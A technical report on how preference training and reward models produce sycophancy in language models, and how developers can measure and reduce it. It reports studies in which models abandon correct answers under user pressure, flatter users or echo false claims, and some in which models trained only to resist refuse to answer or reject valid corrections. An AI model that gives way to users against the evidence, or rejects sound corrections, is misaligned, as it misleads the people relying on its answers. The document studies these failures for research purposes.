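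The second finding conflicts with the first row of Yang and colleagues' table, where pretrained models abandoned correct answers most often. Differences in method probably explain some of the conflict. Yao and colleagues used a plain expression of doubt and read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalate to arguments and citations, and a pretrained model may follow a citation for the same reason that it follows a professor. They also had to filter out incoherent replies from the pretrained models before a judge scored the rest.

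The studies agree more closely about opinions stated along with the question, the kind that this report's prompt pairs flip. Models already tend to follow these opinions before any reward model has scored an answer.

### Sycophancy from data that never mentions the user's opinion

Preference training can still add a lot of sycophancy, even when the preference labels don't favour agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They chose 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly and followed each answer with one of 11 challenges, such as telling the assistant that it was wrong and should admit it. The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

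Almost nothing in the preference data resembles this situation. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user was typically asking for an update the assistant had missed, and both responses complied.

The difference came from the models that wrote the responses. For about half of the data, OLMo's developers had Qwen3-32B write every preferred response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B write every rejected one, on the theory that an assistant can learn from the gap in quality. The larger model backs down under challenge 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

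The Bradley–Terry model shows how this difference could reach the assistant. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the model behind the preferred responses and the model behind the rejected ones give to a response. Given two responses, the log-odds that $y_1$ came from the first model and $y_2$ from the second, and not the other way round, are

$$\log\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)}{p_R(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2\mid x)}{p_R(y_2\mid x)}.$$

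This is a difference between two rewards, so the reward that best fits the labels is $r(x,y)=\log\big(p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x)\big)$. It favours whatever the first model does more often than the second, whether or not anyone wanted to reward it. If this reward carries over to conversations where the user objects, giving in earns a reward of about $\log 22.5\approx3.1$.

As expected, swapping the labels reversed the effect. An assistant trained on these pairs with the original labels gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one trained with the labels swapped. Across 15 assistants trained on data from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the assistants' rates. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected responses had at least as strong an effect as DPO, but fine-tuning on the preferred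 responses alone had less than half the effect.

These experiments trained the assistant directly, but the derivation applies equally to a separate reward model. Flipping users' opinions would not correct the existing data, because it contains hardly any. A developer could add conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer after a challenge, though this would have to counteract a signal spread over the whole dataset. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference. Choosing a less sycophantic model to write the preferred responses may be simpler.

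The increase from 12% to 32% looks much larger than the rise from 60.5% to 63.8% that Yang and colleagues measured for OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues used easier questions and shorter challenges, so their assistant had more room to get worse. In both studies, though, objections were slightly less effective on Tülu 3 after its official DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's preference data with responses from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on how the developer builds the pairs.

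Neither study provides much evidence about human raters. Most of OLMo 3's preference labels were based on the size of the model that wrote the response or came from GPT-4.1, and a GPT judge also labelled Tülu 3's preference data. The results count against the claim that preference training is always the main source of sycophancy, but they don't show how much bias human labels would have added.

### How much a better reward could undo

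A repaired reward model that only prevented the increase during preference training would achieve little on Yang and colleagues' tests. The largest increase was 7.2 points, for Tülu 3 on contested opinions, and without it the score would still have been 84.8%.

But preference training can also remove sycophancy that arose earlier. Blank and colleagues' swapped labels cut OLMo 3's sycophancy from 12% to 0.6%, far below its level before DPO. Those labels favoured the answers of a very weak model, so nobody would want to train on them in practice. A reward that favours correct answers whatever the user says would also push sycophancy down, without favouring weak answers.

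The size of the reduction depends on how the sycophancy is distributed across questions. After SFT, OLMo 3 abandoned 60.5% of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test. If it had the same chance of doing so on every question, an invariant reward with a margin of 1 would lower the rate to 36% at $\beta=1$ and 17% at $\beta=2$ (a larger $\beta$ here means stronger optimisation). If it always gave way on 60.5% of the questions and never on the rest, the same reward would change nothing, because the assistant would never produce a firm answer on those questions for training to reinforce. Real models presumably fall in between, and consistency training could help with questions where the assistant always gives way by supplying the firm answer as a target.

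An ordinary reward model cannot be relied on to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani had their sycophantic models write several answers to each prompt, scored the answers with a public Skywork reward model, and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring ones. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average. If the users in these prompts were right, as in the examples that made the models sycophantic, the reward model may have correctly scored agreement higher, and the models may then have learned to agree with users who were wrong as well. Pairs with both opinions are meant to prevent this.

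### Automated judges and user profiles

In many training pipelines, a language model with written grading criteria replaces both the raters and the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria can reward sycophancy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps against criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and compared it with training against criteria that played the same values down. Emphasising the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The researchers chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values moved sycophancy in both directions, so the experiment shows that grading criteria can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

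They found a larger effect after training. Many assistants receive a profile of the user with each question. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality belonged to someone else. Long analytical text slightly lowered it, so the length of the added text does not explain the increase.

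A profile can imply an opinion, and flipping the stated opinion doesn't change the implied one. To cover this case, a developer would have to replace the whole profile with one that suggests the other answer.

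## When the user's opinion bears on the right answer

Flipping the user's stated opinion while keeping the same correct answer assumes that the opinion carries no information about that answer. This assumption does little harm when the question is about Australia's capital, because a capable model can answer correctly without the user's opinion. But if a user asks about the opening hours of the shop below their flat, their opinion is probably the best evidence available, and a reward model that ignored every opinion would discard that evidence.

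### What an opinion is worth

Bayes' rule gives the weight that an opinion deserves. Let $C$ and $S$ stand for Canberra and Sydney being the capital, and let $u$ be the opinion the user states. Then

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid u)}{P(S\mid u)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(S)}+\log\frac{P(u\mid C)}{P(u\mid S)}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's own confidence in log-odds, and the second is the weight of the user's opinion. Suppose only two answers are possible and the user names the right one with probability $q$, whichever it is. The opinion then adds $\log(q/(1-q))$ to the log-odds of the answer the user suggests.

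| Model's confidence in its answer | How often the user is right | Confidence if the user agrees | Confidence if the user disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 70% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| 99% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 33% |

In the first row, the model is no more confident in one answer than another, so it should adopt the user's view. In the third, the model is 99% sure and a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees, so the model's confidence should fall only to about 98%. With two possible answers, the model should switch to the user's answer only if the user's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence.

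The same weight applies to rewards. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on an answer key has the lowest loss when each margin equals the log-odds that the answer is correct. If users are right with probability $q$, the best agreement weight is therefore $b=\log(q/(1-q))$, which is 1.39 when $q$ is 80%, 0.85 at 70% and 0 at 50%.

So a positive agreement weight isn't always sycophantic. A reward model that gives Canberra a 99% probability should score it 4.6 points above Sydney when the user states no opinion, and still 3.2 points above when a user who is right 80% of the time suggests Sydney. The toy reward model from the first section ranked Sydney first because it gave 2 points for agreement and only 1 for a correct answer to an easy question.

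A user's overall accuracy can overstate how strong a particular opinion is as evidence. Suppose 60% of people say Australia's capital is Sydney when it is actually Canberra, and 95% would say Sydney if that were correct. The answer "Sydney" then multiplies the odds that Sydney is the capital by only 1.6, compared with 4 for an opinion from someone who is right 80% of the time. An opinion is also weaker evidence if the user took it from a source the model has already learned from.

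### What random flips teach

When a developer adds a copy of every example with the user's opinion flipped, users in the combined data are right exactly half the time, however reliable they were in the original data. The best agreement weight is then zero. A reward model trained this way correctly learns that users' opinions in its training data don't help predict the right answer, but it may treat real users' opinions the same way.

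Suppose real users are right 80% of the time, and the reward model is certain about 90% of questions and has no information about the rest. A reward model that always agrees with the user picks the right answer 80% of the time, and one that ignores the user picks it 95% of the time. Using Bayes' rule to combine the user's opinion with the model's own information would raise this to 98%. Under these assumptions, ignoring users achieves most of the possible improvement over always agreeing with them. Ignoring them would reduce accuracy more in settings where users often have information the model lacks, such as doctors asking about their own patients.

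Filtering out questions the reward model cannot judge leaves those where the user's opinion adds little information, so ignoring it is nearly correct. Without the filter, matched pairs also teach the reward model to ignore users' opinions on the questions where they would help most. Even with the filter, the reward model may learn to ignore opinions on easy questions and then do the same on hard ones.

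A model learns a worse rule from data in which the user always prefers a wrong answer, as in the training prompts of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In such data $q=0$, so applying Bayes' rule would mean ruling out whatever the user suggests.

### Separating justified from sycophantic changes

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a change of answer does not by itself show sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, using three versions of each prompt. The first gave some evidence and no opinion. The second added that a named third person expected the outcome, and the third replaced that person with the user. Because the opinion is the same in the last two, any further shift must come from whose opinion it is. The table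 gives the shifts in log-odds for four of the models.

| Model | Shift after a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o mini responded mostly to the opinion itself, whoever held it, whereas Llama 3.2 responded only when the opinion was the user's. GPT-4o mini's total shift of 0.40 matches the result of Bayes' rule for a speaker who is right 60% of the time. The experiment doesn't specify how reliable the speakers are, so it cannot show whether that shift was too large.

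Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each estimate was from the one Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own probabilities for the outcome and the evidence. This reference estimate leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave the opinion exactly the weight it deserved would count as making an error. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that opinions are evidence.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four current models exam questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt described the source of the claim as more accurate on previous questions. Credible sources, such as experts and reference works, influenced the models far more than the user did, though the user influenced them somewhat more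 than a neutral third party. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only an independent grader to see the answer.

These results suggest that much factual sycophancy occurs because the model treats the user's opinion as ordinary information from the prompt but gives it too much weight, and only partly because it is trying to please. If so, training against sycophancy could also make a model less willing to accept good corrections.

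Some signals, such as how certain a user sounds, are hard to classify as evidence or social pressure. In *SWAY*, models generally shifted more when the user sounded more certain, and the paper treats certainty without new content as social pressure. Under Bayes' rule, a larger shift is justified if users who sound certain are right more often. The models' answers alone are not enough to determine this, because it depends on the users.

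### Six cases where flipping the opinion causes trouble

The following examples show how a flip can affect more than the opinion.

| Case | The user writes | Flipped opinion | Does the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand knowledge | "Does the bakery below my flat open on Mondays? I think it does." | "I think it doesn't." | The fact does, but the user is the only source for it |
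| A claim with evidence | "Does my town have over 20,000 people? I think so, because the new census counted 21,400." | "I don't think so, because the new census counted 18,600." | The fact does, but the best-supported answer changes |
| The user's own preference | "Should I order tea or coffee? I prefer tea." | "I prefer coffee." | No |
| A contested question | "Should voting be compulsory? I think it should." | "I think it shouldn't." | There is no agreed answer to keep fixed |
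| An opinion that changes the question | "What is the capital of Georgia? I think it's Atlanta." | "I think it's Tbilisi." | No, because the user means a different Georgia |
| Emotional support | "I failed my driving test again. I think I'm hopeless." | "I failed my driving test again. I don't think I'm hopeless." | The facts do, but a good reply changes |

In the bakery example, the preferred response should accept the user's report in each version, perhaps with a suggestion to check the opening hours, so the label changes with the user's opinion. If the prompt also contains the bakery's published hours, the developer can label by those instead.

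In the census example, the label should depend on the evidence. The developer can build a valid flip by keeping the figure of 21,400 and reversing only the conclusion, so that the user writes "I don't think so, although the new census counted 21,400." The correct answer is then "yes" in both versions, and the pair trains the reward model to rely on the census rather than the user's conclusion. The label also needs to stay fixed when the user gives a bad argument, such as that Sydney must be the capital because it is the largest city.

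When the question is whether tea or coffee is better, the higher-scoring response should change with the user's preference. Pres and colleagues call this kind of requirement *equivariance* and write it as $f(g(x))=g'(f(x))$, meaning that a change $g$ in the input should produce a corresponding change $g'$ in the output. In the reward notation, the developer wants $b$ to be near zero for questions of fact but clearly positive for questions of taste.

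Personalisation aims to adapt to users' tastes, so the wording of the training examples has to distinguish tastes from beliefs. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses the phrase "I like answer A" to suggest a wrong answer to a sum. A model that learned to disregard "I like" might also disregard a real taste, such as a user's liking for tea. A message can also contain both a taste and a belief. If a user wants the lightest laptop and wrongly believes it is model A, the preferred response should respect the wish for a light laptop and correct the belief.

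In the Georgia example, the opinion shows which place the user means, so each version of the prompt needs its own answer. To test for sycophancy, the developer can compare "I think it's Atlanta" with "I think it's Savannah". Both users mean the American state, so the reward model should score "Atlanta" higher in both cases.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a good correction with a similarly ambiguous example, the question of who composed Violin Concerto No. 1. The model answers Tchaikovsky, receives a note about Max Bruch's first violin concerto, and changes its answer to Bruch. But Prokofiev and Shostakovich also wrote first violin concertos, so the note partly identifies which piece the question is about.

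Instructions can also change the task. If a user asks for a leaflet in favour of compulsory voting, the preferred response should be that leaflet, even if the assistant would give a balanced answer to a question on the subject. Instructions that rest on a false premise are harder to handle. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed belief moves with the user's, excluding prompts that brought new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. The leading models scored from about 0 to 28 in conversation and from 17 to 70 on instructions, although the instructions included only those where a model clearly ought to question the premise. The preferred response to such a prompt should point out the false premise, whichever version of the prompt contains it.

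In the driving test example, the preferred responses to both users should convey that failing a test doesn't make someone hopeless. The first user also needs sympathy, so the developer should reword the response for each version. In their test set, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate unverifiable personal claims that are grounded from those that are distorted. Here, the response should acknowledge the user's grounded disappointment without agreeing with the distorted claim "I'm hopeless." Training on flipped opinions about facts may not teach a reward model to respond this way, since Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy and excessive emotional validation depend on the same mechanism.

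### Restricting flips to settled facts

The simplest remedy is to flip opinions only on questions with a well-established answer that the model knows. Under Bayes' rule, an ordinary user's opinion should hardly change the model's confidence in such an answer, so the labels stay correct when the opinion is flipped. The main objection is that the effect of training may spread to questions where the user's opinion is relevant.

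Ma and colleagues found such effects in assistants. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a reference note. They then used DPO to train models to keep correct answers under pressure. In another run, they added examples of accepting good evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

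| Test questions | Resisting pressure only: answers abandoned | Resisting pressure only: errors corrected | Both kinds of example: answers abandoned | Both kinds of example: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

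Training only on resistance made the model much less willing to accept a correction in two of the four sets. On lesser-known facts, however, both resistance and willingness to accept a correction improved.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar side effect without retraining. In two small models, they identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and trust in reliable sources seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

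Larger models show the same association. On questions where half the initial answers were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept a well-supported correction.

These experiments changed assistants rather than reward models, which might generalise differently. Like the filter, the restriction leaves out hard questions. It also leaves out disputed ones.

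### Adding examples in which the model should change its answer

A developer can try to limit the spread by including good corrections in the training data. In the last two columns of the table above, training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours on three of the four sets. The combination worked less well for other models. Qwen3 8B, which already resisted most pressure, abandoned correct answers more often on three of the four sets after the same training.

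Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) obtained a clearer improvement in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small language models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored points for being correct and for leading to correct answers later in the debate. They used pairs of replies with different scores as preference data, with equal numbers of cases for accepting and resisting a suggestion. The results for Llama 3.1 70B follow.

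| Training | Accuracy when it should resist | Accuracy when it should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance nearly eliminated good corrections. It also did not improve resistance for this model, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training on both gave the best result in each column. But the test questions came from the same debate procedure as the training data, so the table may overstate how well the method works elsewhere.

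Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a smaller model trained this way changed its answer. The model's own probabilities for the two answers predicted its decision about 96% of the time, and the confidence expressed in the debate did not significantly improve the prediction. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model relied on its prior knowledge and showed little sign of weighing the speaker's reliability. This works for trivia, where the model often recognises the right answer once someone suggests it, but it doesn't work in the bakery example.

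*Room to Reconsider*, a 2026 paper on reply length, reports that even a challenge that supplies no information can lead a model to correct itself if the model has room to reason before answering. A developer who labels every change of answer after a bare "Are you sure?" as sycophantic would discourage these corrections too.

### Stating how reliable the user is

Another remedy is to state the user's reliability in the prompt and make the training data match it. Users who report being right on 90% of similar questions would suggest the correct answer in 90% of their examples, and users who report 50% would suggest it in half. The labels would still come from an answer key. On questions the reward model cannot judge, the best agreement weight would then be 2.20 for the first group and zero for the second.

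This design loses the exact balance of matched flips, because each matched pair has one right and one wrong suggestion, which fixes the accuracy at 50%. It also needs the questions that the usual filter removes, which are those the reward model cannot answer. If the model can already answer a question, it can predict the label without using the stated reliability.

Grading against an answer key sometimes penalizes a model for accepting credible evidence that happens to be wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether an update is justified should depend on the information available at the time. The two standards agree on average if sources in the training data are right as often as their descriptions imply, because the occasional penalty for trusting a source with 90% accuracy teaches the reward model that the source is wrong 10% of the time.

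Users seldom state their accuracy, however, and some would lie about it. Suppose half of the users who claim 95% accuracy are telling the truth and the other half are guessing between two answers. As a group, they are right 72.5% of the time, so their opinions should get a weight of 0.97 instead of 2.94. Wei and colleagues' example of a professor of mathematics who endorsed absurd sums shows what can happen when a model takes a claimed credential at face value. The developer would have to estimate how often such claims are true, which may differ between a medical service and a public chatbot.

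Current models already respond to stated accuracy, which suggests that a reward model could learn to use it, but no published experiment seems to have trained one to do so. In the closest attempt, Atwell and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give estimates that agree better with Bayes' rule, using supervised fine-tuning in one version and DPO in another. The extra shift towards the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.41 with DPO.

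The fine-tuned model also began to shift its estimates by 0.66 in response to a third person's opinion, which had hardly affected it before. The training should have discouraged this, because it used the same target estimate whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third person's or the user's. When the researchers averaged several sampled estimates instead of taking one, fine-tuning increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while DPO reduced it to 0.34. The approach looks promising with DPO, but the evidence comes from a single very small model.

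### Asking for balance on contested questions

A question such as whether voting should be compulsory has no correct answer for the developer to mark as preferred. Human raters' choices are a poor substitute because raters tend to favor agreeable responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, on contested moral and interpersonal claims, raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14.7 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 19.6 in Chatbot Arena and 3.3 in Community Alignment.

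The developer can instead choose labels that treat both users the same. One way is to prefer a response that sets out the main arguments on each side over one that simply agrees with the user, whichever side the user takes. Another is to write two one-sided responses of equal quality, one for compulsory voting and one against, and label them a tie under both opinions. If $a$ is now the reward model's own leaning towards one side, the two margins are $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the loss for the ties is lowest when both $a$ and $b$ are zero. The margin penalty described earlier would remove only $b$, so the reward model could still favour one side with every user.

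Someone has to decide which questions are contested, and a mistake in either direction does harm. If a developer treated the human causes of climate change as an open question, the reward model would learn to score false balance above a correct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a claim contested when there is substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, and they put claims based on faith or values in a separate category. These categories help with clear cases, but people who disagree about a question often also disagree about whether it is open.

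A balanced answer can also be unhelpful. A user who asks which of two essays is better probably wants a choice, and a reward model trained on ties may favour evasive answers. The developer could allow a definite judgement as long as it stays the same when the user's opinion changes.

*SWAY* tested this kind of consistency on contested yes-or-no questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic had mixed results and made some of them worse. A longer prompt with ten worked examples led models to consider the opposite suggestion before answering. This brought most models close to zero sycophancy, but it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further into contradicting users. With the most confident suggestions, Haiku answered "yes" about 2.4 times as often when the user suggested "no" as when the user suggested "yes". Because the models could answer only "yes" or "no", the experiment shows that prompting can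 make verdicts more consistent, but not that it produces balanced answers.

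## How to test whether the training worked

A developer who has trained a reward model on examples with the user's opinion flipped should test the reward model first, then an assistant trained against it. Scoring a fixed set of responses takes little compute and shows whether the reward still depends on the user's opinion. But it can't show how the assistant will behave, because the assistant may start out sycophantic and optimisation favours unusual responses that the fixed set may lack.

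### Measuring the reward model

The developer takes questions that did not appear in training and uses the reward model to score a correct and an incorrect response to each. Each question has three versions, in which the user suggests the correct answer, suggests the incorrect one, or states no opinion. Let $M_i^{+}$, $M_i^{-}$ and $M_i^{0}$ be the margins for question $i$ in these versions.

The *change in margin* is $D_i=M_i^{+}-M_i^{-}$, which equals twice the agreement weight $b$ in the earlier examples. The *reversal rate* is the share of questions on which the correct response scores higher than the incorrect one under one user opinion and lower under the other. *Accuracy* is the share of questions with a positive margin. The developer should calculate it separately for cases where the user is right, is wrong or gives no opinion.

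Suppose four reward models give the same scores when the user states no opinion. The correct response then leads the incorrect one by 3 points on 40% of the questions and by 1 point on another 40%, and it trails by half a point on the remaining 20%. When the user states an opinion, the sycophantic model adds 1.5 points to a response that agrees with the user, the contrarian model subtracts 1.5, and the invariant model does neither. The mixed model adds 1.5 points on half of the questions in each group and subtracts 1.5 on the other half.

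| Reward model | Accuracy, user right | Accuracy, user silent | Accuracy, user wrong | Reversal rate | Average $D_i$ | Average size of $D_i$, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sycophantic | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| invariant | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| contrarian | 40% | 80% | 100% | 60% | −3 | 3 |
| mixed | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0 | 3 |

A developer who tested only with mistaken users would choose the contrarian model, which gets every question right for them. Testing with users who are right as well would reveal its errors. The mixed model is harder to detect because it is equally accurate for both kinds of user and its average change in margin is zero. Only the reversal rate and the average size of $D_i$ show how much it depends on the user's opinion.

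With a real reward model, that average size will never be exactly zero, since almost any edit to a prompt moves the scores a little. The developer can measure this background movement by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm asking for a quiz". Another useful test is to add a sentence that mentions Sydney without endorsing it. Yao and colleagues ran this kind of test on assistants and found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" raised the probability of B. The increase was 50–100% as large as when a professor said that the answer was B. If reward models behave similarly, part of an apparent bonus for agreement is a bonus for repeating a word from the prompt.

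The change in margin also depends on the scale of the rewards. Developers can correct for this by dividing the change by the typical margin for users who state no opinion. The reversal rate doesn't depend on the scale, but it falls if the model merely becomes more confident in its answers, as does the rate of changed answers in assistants. Developers should therefore report both the change in margin and the reversal rate.

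Small test sets can't reliably detect small improvements. If training reduces how often the reward model prefers the user's wrong suggestion from 24% of questions to 20%, the developer needs about 1,700 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are usually enough if both models score the same questions. The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

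### Raising the optimisation pressure

A reward model might rank plain answers correctly for every user but give its highest score to an unusually persuasive argument for the user's wrong answer. If 1% of the base policy's responses contain such an argument, a test on typical responses will probably miss the problem, but best-of-$N$ sampling will select one of these responses more often as $N$ grows.

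| Responses sampled ($N$) | Share of prompts on which best-of-N selects the persuasive wrong argument |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The developer should therefore measure sycophancy at several values of $N$, or at several points during reinforcement learning. The measurements should compare the base policy, an assistant optimised against an ordinary reward model, and one optimised against the reward model trained on flips. Both reward models should start from the same language model. In reinforcement learning, the developer should compare the two optimised assistants at equal KL divergence from the base policy, because a reward model with larger scores moves the policy further at the same $\beta$.

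### Opinion tests and SycophancyEval

The developer can use published tests to find out whether the optimised assistant is sycophantic. The opinion tests that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 are among the oldest. Wei and colleagues took their survey questions from these tests. In each question, a short biography implies the user's view, and the score is the share of answers that match that view. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

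Yang and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral score, which is correct only if the users' views are balanced. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer would score 70% if 70% of the users agreed with that answer. A developer can avoid this by asking each question twice, with opposite biographies, and counting how often the answer changes to match the user's view. The score can also mislead if the assistant declines to take sides, because Yang and colleagues removed unclear answers before scoring. If an assistant declined 95% of the questions, its score would be based on the other 5%, so the share of removed answers should be reported with the score.

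SycophancyEval, the test set released with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, covers four behaviours.

| Test | What the user does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Says they like, dislike, wrote or did not write a poem, argument or mathematical solution | How often the feedback is more positive than with no such remark |
| "Are you sure?" | Doubts the assistant's answer | How often the assistant wrongly admits a mistake or drops a correct answer |
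| Answer | Tentatively suggests the correct answer, rejects it or suggests a wrong one | Change in accuracy |
| Mimicry | Attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet | How often the reply repeats the wrong name without giving the right one |

The answer test includes users who are right, which many later tests leave out. Its separate results are more useful than the researchers' summary score, which averages the change in accuracy over the three kinds of suggestion. If accuracy rose 20 points after correct suggestions and fell 10 points after each of the other two kinds, the summary score would be zero.

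The other three tests also have gaps. The "Are you sure?" test counts unnecessary apologies separately from changed answers, which matters because the two rates can differ greatly. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. But the test measures only what happens to correct answers, so an assistant that refused every correction would do well. The mimicry test searches replies for the poets' names, so it would count "I don't think Sylvia Plath wrote this" as sycophantic if the reply did not name the real author. In the feedback test, GPT-4 judges how positive the feedback is, so a warmer tone towards an author could raise the score even if the criticism stayed the same.

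### Harmful and helpful changes of answer

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) separated changes towards a wrong answer (*regressive* sycophancy) from changes towards a correct one (*progressive* sycophancy). It tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions and found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. That figure combines both directions, so it doesn't show how often the user's objection made an answer worse.

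An invented example shows why the total can mislead. Three assistants each answer 60% of questions correctly at first. A user then objects to every answer, proposing a wrong answer where the assistant was right and the correct answer where it was wrong.

| Assistant | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Answers changed in total | Accuracy after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
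| gives way half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| never gives way | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| gives way mostly when wrong | 10% | 80% | 38% | 86% |

The assistant that never changes its answer scores best of the three on total changes, but its final accuracy is 26 points lower than that of the assistant that changes its answers selectively. A developer should report the first two columns separately and check that training lowers the first without lowering the second.

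*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) defines sycophancy differently for single-turn and multi-turn trials. In its 1.2 million trials, a user makes a false medical claim that physicians had checked. In multi-turn trials, the researchers kept only cases where the model first answered correctly, so any later switch follows the user's claim. In single-turn trials, the claim comes with the question, and a wrong answer counts as sycophantic if it matches the claim, though the model might have answered some of those questions wrong without it. The researchers also ran single-turn trials with the verified answer in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for a wrong answer.

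The same statement of opinion can sway a model much more when it comes after the model's answer than when it comes before the question. When Yao and colleagues put "I think the answer is B" before a question, post-trained models switched to the wrong option on 12 to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the user wrote it after the model's answer, the rates were 61 to 100%. A single-turn test could therefore make an assistant look far more robust than it would be in conversation. The models answered with a single letter and were small (7 to 8 billion parameters in the main experiments), so the gap may be different for larger models that reason before they answer.

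### Opposite nudges without an answer key

Many questions have no answer key, so *SWAY* nudges the model in opposite directions. The *SWAY* score, described earlier, is zero if the direction of the nudge makes no difference. The researchers tested six models on moral disputes from Reddit, choosing the better of two responses, and debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter.

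On the moral disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average score, 0.13, and Mistral Large 3 the highest, 0.52. These scores mean that Claude gave a given verdict about 1.3 times as often when the user nudged it towards that verdict as when the user nudged it away, and Mistral about 3.3 times as often. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B were the most sycophantic on debate questions, with scores of 0.64 and 0.66.

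The wording of the user's opinion changed the results considerably. When choosing between two responses, Llama 4 scored 1.83 after "Consider that it's certainly A" but stayed near zero when the user put the same view as a question, such as "Isn't it probably A?" A developer who trained on one phrasing and tested on another could conclude that the training had worked when the test phrasing just had less influence on the model.

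The score also has a mathematical weakness because it depends on which answer is used as the reference. Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time when nudged towards "yes" and 80% when nudged away. The score is $\log_{10}(0.9/0.8)=0.05$ with "yes" as the reference answer and $\log_{10}(0.2/0.1)=0.30$ with "no", although the behaviour is identical. The difference in log-odds is 0.81 in natural logarithms either way.

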